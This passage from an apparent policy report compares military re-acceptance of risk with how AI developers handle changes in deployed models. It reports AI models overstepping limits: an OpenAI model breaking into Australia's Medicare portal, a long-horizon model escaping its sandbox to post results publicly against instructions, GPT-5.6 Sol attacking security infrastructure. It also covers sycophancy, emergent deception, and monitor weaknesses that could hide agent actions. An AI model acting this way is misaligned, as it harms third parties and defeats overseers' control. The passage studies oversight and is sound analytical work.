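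Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects the training examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the examples made it clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

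That result could occur without the model becoming more capable. A firm that fine-tuned a model on its own code and then tested only its coding would see a normal score and miss the problem. Under the military standard this would be a new hazard, but nobody would know of it until someone asked the model about something else. A regression test for a fine-tuned model therefore has to cover subjects outside the fine-tuning data.

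### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers sometimes keep training a model under the same name. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on *The Last Ones*. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps. In a later post, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

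The success rate on *The Last Ones* doubled, but each checkpoint had only ten attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded overall, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, where the older one had never succeeded, is some further evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the data can't show by how much.

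AISI concluded only that later versions of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates". That is enough to matter to someone keeping a risk file. On Gill's strict reading, the new weights alone would require a new acceptance. Under 4.3.8, a developer could argue that the risk level had not risen, and ten attempts would leave plenty of room for that argument.

### When testers repair the test

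Some measured gains come from corrections to the test. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had been carefully reviewed before its release, and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, the checking program required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, although the instructions never mentioned this. The researchers repaired the tasks and ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points. On five tasks, the success rate rose from 15 percent or less to more than half, largely because the old checker had been rejecting valid solutions.

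The order of the models hardly changed, which is reassuring for identifying the best model but less helpful for determining whether a model is above 50 percent. A model that scores 44 percent on the old version and 56 percent on the repaired one has crossed that line, even though neither the model nor the software around it has changed. Under 4.3.7 the official then has to accept the corrected risk.

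Tests also become less reliable over time. Twelve of the 28 faulty tasks broke after release because they depended on something that later changed, such as a software package or a website. A developer that repeats its January test in July could therefore see its model's score fall because a download link had stopped working, and wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a new set of tasks and new testing software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Retesting old models is the simplest way to avoid mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model, but it works only while the old versions can still be run.

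### From a test score to a probability of harm

These tests measure how often a model succeeds at an assigned task, not the probability of a mishap, which the military standard requires. The probability of harm also depends on how many people try, whether they can use the model's output, and what obstacles they face. In AISI's simulated networks, there are no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues point out that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching public code in private, but needing that many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay undetected on a live network.

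Suppose that the standard covers deliberate attacks, and that analysts put the yearly probability of a fatal attack with a certain model at 6 in 10,000, assuming the model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts. A new checkpoint succeeds in 60 percent. If nothing else has changed, the probability doubles to 12 in 10,000, which moves the hazard from Remote to Occasional on the standard's example scale. The risk rises from Serious to High, and the most senior official has to decide whether to accept it. If the analysts had started from 6 in 100,000, the same doubling would have left the hazard at Remote, and 4.3.8 would not have required anybody to sign. Whether the same test result requires a signature therefore depends on the starting estimate, which comes mostly from judgment about attackers and defenders.

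Records of real incidents would provide that estimate if they included failed attempts, but few victims or developers have a complete count of attempts. Better capability tests won't provide it. Tests with active defenders would provide some of the missing evidence, and AISI plans to run some.

The narrower dispute, about how far a released model's abilities move, is much easier to settle. Testers would have to freeze one model at release and test it every three months for a year. Each time, they would run it at several budgets, first with the original scaffold and prompts and then with the best ones publicly available at that point. The difference between the two sets of scores would be the gain from what outsiders had invented. Any drift in the scores with the original setup would mean the test was faulty. None of the studies above does this, since they mostly compare setups that already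 existed when testing began.

This testing would not cost very much. Reliably detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent takes about 400 runs of each setup, spread over many tasks. Four rounds of testing at three budgets would come to 9,600 runs, or about $96,000 at $10 a run, the average AISI paid in its hacking exercises. Long simulated attacks would cost more, and hiring experts to find the best scaffold each quarter would add to the total. If the developer had published its forecast at release, anyone could compare it with the measured gain. Results from one model would show little, because a new kind of technique might arrive in any year or in none. Testers would have to repeat the exercise on several models before they could say how wide a margin ought to be.

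## Whether changes are noticed in time

Nobody can re-accept a risk that has increased until someone notices the increase and a person who can reopen the decision learns of it. Published accounts of six cases, two from engineering and four from AI, show how long these steps can take. Of the AI cases, two concern a chatbot's behavior more than its abilities, and one involves a model that its developer never released.

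### Two systems that outgrew their assessments

The US Army's Patriot air defense system was designed for use against aircraft in Europe, where crews would run it for only a few hours before moving on. In Saudi Arabia, after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, crews kept Patriots in fixed positions to defend against Scud missiles, which fly at about five times the speed of sound. GAO's audit for Congress, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), explains what went wrong.

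The Patriot's computer lost a little precision each time it converted its clock reading for a calculation, and the error grew the longer the system ran. The error shifted the area of sky where the radar looked for an approaching missile by 55 meters after 8 hours, 137 meters after 20 hours, and 687 meters after 100 hours. By 20 hours, the radar could no longer track a Scud.

American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriot systems because they feared the recorders might shut the systems down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on February 11, 1991, the Army office that maintained the software received their data, which showed a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. The shift grows steadily and the system fails at 50 percent, so it would fail after 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20). GAO found that officials never used the data to work this out, because they assumed nobody else ran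 a Patriot for that long.

Army officials corrected the Patriot missile software and released the new version on February 16, 1991. On February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. On February 25 a Scud struck a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery there had been on for over 100 hours, so its last continuous run must have begun at about the time of the warning. It had probably been unable to track a Scud for more than three days. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have fixed the problem. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26.

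The office knew of the fault two weeks before the deaths, but the crew had no usable limit. An earlier edition of MIL-STD-882 was in force, but GAO mentions neither it nor any other rule that required a reassessment. The current edition would have required the program to consider the new mission, although a lawyer could still object that an enemy attack is not an unintentional mishap.

With Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the manufacturer made the change itself. The aircraft's flight control software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically, and Boeing gave it more authority to do so after analyzing its hazards. A panel of aviation authorities later found that MCAS had not been properly evaluated in the certification documents Boeing submitted to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and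 Approval*. The panel also blamed the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of what the software did and its "limited involvement" in oversight, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

Boeing's engineers knew about the change they had made, but the regulators who could have reopened the assessment didn't know enough to ask about it. The panel concluded that the FAA had failed to apply its own rules, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

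The aircraft entered service in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual telling crews how to respond if the trim system ran away. A second crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019 (dates from the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, 2019). The two crashes killed 346 people. As with the Patriot, the people in charge had some warning before the later deaths, but the advice they gave operators proved insufficient.

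### Changes that users could see

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also reports that users complained before OpenAI withdrew the update.

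OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that the update had been through. The company tested the model on sets of questions, had experienced staff talk to it, ran safety tests, and offered it to a small number of users. The model generally did well on the question sets, and the users liked it. Its fault was that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing them, so a trial that measured their approval was very unlikely to reveal it.

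Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of excessive flattery and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for flattery. The company's safety tests, which could block a release, mainly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI's managers weighed the testers' unease against the good metrics and released the model, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

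Testing the update's changes separately had not revealed the problem either. Each had looked beneficial, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. An official who accepted each change on its own evidence could therefore have approved a combination they would have rejected as a whole.

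OpenAI's release process required a review of the update, so the failure was in the content of the review. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release and to announce even small updates.

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody made an unauthorized change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Without any new training, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. Users noticed, and the problem was fixed after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had circumvented it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

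In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The company traced this to a software update that added outdated instructions to the bot at about 11 p.m. on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company said it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8. If that means Pacific time, staff noticed within 13 hours, and the update stayed live for at least three more.

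Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to an earlier change, a line xAI added to Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If that line contributed, the delay was a few days instead of a few hours. The promise to publish prompts helped outsiders find this edit, but it may not have helped with the July 7 update, because those instructions were added through separate code.

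### Changes that only the developer's records could show

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using its Claude models to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and human operators made the main decisions. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful.

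This is the only one of the six cases in which outsiders clearly raised a released model's effective capability. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers' framework mostly connected ordinary, freely available security tools. The attackers divided the work into small jobs that looked harmless one at a time and claimed to be doing defensive testing. They were eventually detected because of the sustained volume of their activity, so a smaller or slower campaign might have gone unnoticed.

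Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long it took to detect. After detecting it, staff spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. They also improved the company's classifiers, but Anthropic does not mention deciding again whether the risk of offering the model was still acceptable. Its policy at the time, which had a six-month trigger for new scaffolds, did not clearly require a new decision.

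The longest delay with firm dates was in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had given it research questions to answer from published statistics. Early on June 19, Australian time, the model failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance program. The government's systems did not detect the intrusion, and the prime minister said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

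Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges by date, show what happened next:

- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, 54 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, a search that the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.
- On September 10, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an Australian government address meant for tip-offs from the public.
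- On September 11, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, staff found it in a daily check of the inbox.
- On September 15, they confirmed the weakness in the portal.
- About four days after that, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard of it.

News of the intrusion also spread slowly inside OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not know about the intrusion when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, although others at the company did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

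No rule clearly required OpenAI to reassess anything. The European code might have called for a new report on a similar public model, but its deadline starts only when the developer makes the discovery, which came after the 54 days. MIL-STD-882 would have required a signature for any known risk before the test began.

### Comparing the delays

The table gives the time from each change to the first recorded sign that somebody responsible had noticed it. For Medicare, the time is counted from the intrusion, because nobody has said when the model became able to carry it out.

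| Case | Change | Noticed | Who noticed | Delay | Did a rule require a reassessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Longer use, from 1990 | February 11, 1991 | Israeli users, from recorded data | Up to about six months | GAO names none |
| 737 MAX | Before service began in 2017 | After the crash of October 29, 2018 | Accident investigators and regulators | More than a year | Yes, but the FAA did not fully apply its rules |
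| GPT-4o | April 24–25, 2025 | April 27 | Users and OpenAI staff | Two to three days | Yes, a review before release, with no test for the fault |
| Grok, May | May 14, 2025 | Same day | Users | Hours | Yes, a prompt review, which somebody circumvented |
| Grok, July | July 7, 2025 | July 8 | xAI staff, by their own account | Under 13 hours | Unclear |
| Espionage | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring | Unknown | Not at once |
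| Medicare | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | OpenAI's review of old runs | Up to 54 days | None clearly |

Visibility seems to explain most of the difference. When a chatbot praises Hitler in public, thousands of people can see it and complain within hours. Outsiders couldn't read the records of OpenAI's training runs, and the Australian staff who ran the portal didn't know it had been accessed. Two related cases fit the pattern. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face for about a week. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its own models' break-ins.

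That is a problem for re-acceptance, because the most important hazards are generally the less visible ones. A person who uses a model to plan an attack won't report to the developer that it helped.

Time was also lost after someone had noticed a problem. Patriot officials had the information for two weeks, and OpenAI's security team had it for four weeks before telling the government. In the GPT-4o case, the warning came before the release. Better monitoring would not have prevented these delays, because the people who had the information either lacked the authority to act or did not think it serious enough to pass on. The military rule's automatic escalation to a more senior official would help, but only if analysts rate the risk correctly, which the Patriot office failed to do.

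### What the proposed triggers would have caught

A compute trigger would have caught none of the changes to released models. Grok's prompt edits and the attackers' framework used no training compute. OpenAI has not published how much compute the GPT-4o update used, but the update adjusted an existing model, so a fourfold increase is very unlikely. A compute trigger might have required tests of the experimental model that broke into the Medicare portal, if that model was much larger than its predecessor. But the intrusion happened while OpenAI was already training and testing the model.

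Testing every six months would usually miss changes that last only hours or days. The faulty GPT-4o was in use for about five days. If testers test the model on one random day in every 182, they have about a one in 36 chance of doing so while the fault exists. For Grok's July update, which lasted 16 hours, the chance is about one in 270. Testers would also need a test for flattery in the first case or antisemitism in the second.

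The schedule works better for faults that persist. Testers would have had at least two chances to find the 737 MAX's problem between its entry into service and the first crash, provided they simulated a sensor failure. In the Medicare case, a review of training records every six months would have found the intrusion after about three months on average, longer than the 54 days OpenAI took. But OpenAI looked only because of the Hugging Face attack, and without it a routine review might have been the only way to discover the intrusion.

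A safety margin would have been most useful against the espionage campaign. The attackers used ordinary tools, so before Anthropic released the model, testers with a good scaffold could probably have measured much of what the attackers' framework added. It is less certain that Anthropic would have forecast enough improvement. Its tests had shown hacking abilities doubling in six months, and it still wrote that the speed of change in real attacks stood out. A margin on hacking scores would have done nothing about Grok or GPT-4o, because the models' abilities were not the problem in those cases.

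A margin in the forecast could have helped indirectly in the Medicare case. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If he was right, a cautious forecast would have assumed that the model could break into a poorly defended website. That would have given the company a reason to confine the model more tightly during training, or to read the records during the runs.

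Reviewing each change before it takes effect, as Task 304 requires, covers other cases on the list. GPT-4o, Grok and the 737 MAX were all changed by the company that ran or built them, which could have examined the hazards first. OpenAI did so, but with the wrong tests. The military rule would have triggered a review in all three cases, but the review needed to be broader, and someone had to be willing to act on an expert's doubts. The espionage and Medicare cases needed people or software to monitor what the model did.

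### The cases nobody noticed

All of these cases came to light, so they can't show how often a change goes unnoticed. They also make delays look shorter than they are. Suppose 100 models change on the same day, and developers notice half of the changes after 2 days and the rest after 300 days. A researcher who collects cases on day 90 finds 50, with an average delay of 2 days, while the true average is 151 days. A list drawn up in July 2026 would have missed the Medicare case, and a list drawn up today presumably lacks others.

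The sample is small and skewed in other ways. Reporters wrote about these cases because they were embarrassing, harmful or new. The dates for the AI cases come mostly from the companies responsible. The espionage campaign is the only clear example of outsiders making a released model more capable, and it is also the only case without a starting date. All four AI cases involve models running on the developer's own servers, where records exist, and none involves an open-weight model.

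Mandatory reporting would provide better evidence of whether changes are noticed in time. Companies could choose whether to tell Australia about a breach by one of their AI models, and the United States has no general rule requiring them to disclose dangerous AI behavior. Australian law requires firms to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, and the government was considering a matching rule for AI companies, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting compulsory within a fixed time, but had not said what the time limit would be, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

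A 72-hour limit counted from discovery would have moved OpenAI's notice from September 10 to about August 15. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, and it could give a company a reason not to search its old records. The Australian plan partly addresses this by offering some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly.

Incident reports would show how quickly developers notice changes if each gave the date of the change, the date of the first evidence in the company's records, the date an employee first understood it, and the date someone with the power to restrict the model was told. Each report should also include how the company found out. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and publishing those dates for everything it finds would be a considerable improvement on six stories.

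Developers could also estimate how many incidents they miss, for example by having two teams search the same records separately. If one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two teams using the same software would tend to overlook the same incidents, making the estimate too low.

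Another way to test detection is to plant changes on purpose. An outside tester could run an unfamiliar scaffold against a developer's service, or arrange an unauthorized edit to a system prompt on a test copy, and time the response. Twenty such trials would give only a rough estimate. If monitors missed six, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. That would still be more than any developer in these cases has published.

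Neither method works for open-weight models that strangers run themselves. Researchers can search for published scaffolds and fine-tuned versions, and compare the date each appeared with the date the original developer first tested it. This search would miss privately modified copies, and the only evidence of those may come from people harmed by them.

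## What happens to a deployed model while its risk is reassessed

When a developer learns that a released model is more dangerous than expected, somebody has to decide whether people can keep using the model while staff measure the risk and look for a fix. MIL-STD-882E requires an official to accept the revised risk, but its paragraphs on re-acceptance set no deadline for the signature and do not specify whether use must stop until the official signs.

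### Grounding the fleet or accepting the risk for a time

Gill's 2012 briefing is clearer. It requires the new acceptance before exposure continues. The military can "ground the fleet", which means it stops using the system until engineers have fixed every copy, or an official can accept the higher risk for a limited period while the program funds and installs the fix.

Gill says that grounding is generally unacceptable to the people who fight, because their missions need the equipment. Grounding reduces the risk that the analysts rated, but may increase other risks outside their assessment. If a unit without helicopters has to send supplies by road, for example, more soldiers could die on the road than would have died in the faulty helicopters.

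If the official chooses to continue, Gill wants a set period for funding and installing the fix. She also wants the program to give crews warnings, new procedures, training and protective equipment immediately. She expects these interim measures only to inform people of the danger and perhaps reduce it slightly. Most of the protection therefore comes from the deadline, but she does not explain what happens if the fix is not installed by then.

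The earlier example of a drone whose weapon could release on the ground shows how much the date matters. Suppose the accident has a probability of five in 1,000 over a drone's ten-year life, which makes the risk High. A fleet of 1,000 drones would have about five accidents in ten years, or 0.25 in six months. An official who signs for six months accepts about a 22 percent chance that somebody dies before engineers replace the mechanism. If the replacement takes two years, the chance is about 63 percent.

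### What a developer can still control

Taking down a model that runs on the developer's own servers is technically easy. OpenAI already has systems for taking down the models it serves to customers, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A developer can also take partial measures that are mostly unavailable for a helicopter fleet, because it can change every customer's copy at once.

| Measure | What users lose | What danger remains |
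|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model or return to an earlier one | The model, though a weaker one may replace it | Attackers may switch to a rival's model |
| Restrict it to approved users | All access, for everyone else | Misuse by approved users or through stolen accounts |
| Tighten the safeguards | Legitimate requests that a stricter filter blocks | Whatever the new filter misses |
| Continue under a dated acceptance | Nothing | The whole revised risk until the date |

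OpenAI took the first course with the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, when it restored the previous version.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do none of this to the copies people have downloaded, so the decision to publish has to account for later gains in capability. The developer can still stop distributing the file, warn the public and help likely victims fix their software. It can also ask companies that host the model for their customers to withdraw it, which would inconvenience casual misusers but hardly affect anyone who can run the model on their own hardware. These steps resemble Gill's interim warnings, except that the developer can't later fix the downloaded copies.

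The four views would treat a model differently during reassessment. With a safety margin, officials in effect accept the interim risk in advance, so nobody has to stop using the model until it exceeds the forecast. Compute triggers and calendar rules determine when staff test the model, but it stays in use during testing. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment. If officials accept risk separately for each application, a hospital can switch off its tool while a law firm keeps using the same model.

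### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Five events in 2026 show what developers actually do. Only one of them took a widely available model away from its users.

| Event | Was the model in public use? | Interruption | Who let it resume or go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a long-running model from its staff | No | OpenAI gives no dates | OpenAI |
| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, though only selected partners had Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable 5 | The US government |
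| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | Not when OpenAI raised its rating | Slower development from August 7, then limited access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's August training pause | No | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September training pause | No | 11 days, ending October 1 | OpenAI |

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners who work on cyber defense. On June 12 the US Department of Commerce placed both under export controls, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts.

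The order was a reassessment of risk, if Anthropic has described the reason correctly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards with certain prompts, and that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* gives the same reason, but says only that this "appears" to have been the issue. The model's weights had not changed, but the researchers' finding was, in the military rule's terms, new knowledge about a safeguard on which the release depended.

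The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A developer that wants to use partial measures in an emergency has to build the tools for them beforehand, including a way to tell its users apart.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, it disagreed that a narrow bypass should lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In later tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers could check the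 results by running the same prompts on the models it named.

Before access resumed, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30.

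That approval is the closest any of the five events came to an outside official accepting a risk. Some risk remained, since Anthropic expects people to find more bypasses and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. But Anthropic does not name an official who accepted that risk, describe conditions under which the approval would lapse, or give an end date.

### Limits on Astra, and a released model that stayed available

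OpenAI raised its rating of GPT-6 Astra before customers had the model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

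On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a response in which ordinary customers would get a version with stronger safeguards, a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities, and a program called Daybreak Blue would later extend access to more people who defend computer systems.

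This resembles accepting one model's risk in two configurations, each with its own users and safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters supplement the model's refusals. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to hacking. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not say who made that judgment.

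GPT-5.6 Sol is arguably the more instructive case, because customers already had it. Sol took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later gave Sol, without its usual safeguards, very hard hacking exercises with bait nearby. In 56 percent of tests, Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the exercise, which Astra never did.

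These results changed the estimated risk of a model already in public use, but OpenAI's accounts of August 18 and September 1 mention no new limit on customers' use of it. OpenAI reasoned from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the attack. This may well be true, and it is a sensible reason to keep a model available. But protection then depends almost entirely on the classifier and the monitors, which the attack did not test. The military rule would have required an official to consider whether the new evidence raised the risk level with those safeguards in place, and to sign again if it did.

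### The pauses inside OpenAI

OpenAI's other three decisions concerned models that only its own staff and systems were using. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment to post results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only to an internal channel. The tests OpenAI ran before deployment had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused access.

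Staff then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. They replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following weeks.

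One of those supposedly low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out. Under MIL-STD-882E, analysts rate a hazard by the harm that could result, so the timeout would not lower the rating. OpenAI's staff may have had good reasons for their low rating, such as the small scale of the work on that machine, but as far as the company's account shows, nobody outside it reviewed the rating.

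The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from generating output in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company isolated its research computers more strictly and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it watches. The largest run restarted on August 28, but some smaller ones were still on hold on September 1.

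The new monitoring rules provide for a nearly automatic pause. When the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In the Sol case, by contrast, the model stayed available to customers while OpenAI worked out what had happened.

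On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI expected to need further pauses as AI develops. It moved training off the live internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training and internal use on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

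That pause has therefore ended, and so has the main part of the August one. OpenAI itself decided that its condition had been met. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

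Since November, OpenAI has also required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, as Raj reports. A central system can block further output from a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop it. Together, these measures are quite close to an acceptance for a specified configuration. However, the safety cases may not yet be very rigorous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called full safety cases an aspiration. The requirement also covers only research, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that research settings differ from customers' use of released models.

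### Who decides when the risk rises

Under MIL-STD-882E, a rising risk goes to more and more senior officials, and the users' representative must concur once it reaches Serious.

AI companies do not escalate the decision in this way, because top executives make it from the start. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, whatever the level of risk. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, but requesting a review does not suspend a model.

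Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI therefore has an acceptance authority on paper, but in its accounts of the five events it never names the person who used that authority.

The company officials are senior enough, but they have a large stake in the answer. A program executive officer oversees several programs and can more easily rule against one, whereas a chief executive who withdraws a flagship model damages the only company he runs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs the agreement of anyone who represents the people at risk.

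A former Anthropic policy, adopted in May 2025, let the two executives approve faster substitutes if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, provided the substitutes gave the same assurance. If none would do, the company would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. This was stricter than Gill's temporary acceptance, because the substitute had to reduce the risk as much as the missing safeguard would have. The original 2023 policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin that the 2026 rewrite abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

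Regulators' powers over deployed models vary. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. The US Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5, but these govern who may receive a technology and have no obvious connection to whether a safeguard works. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and some 80 other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but a lawsuit is a slow way to interrupt a model's deployment.

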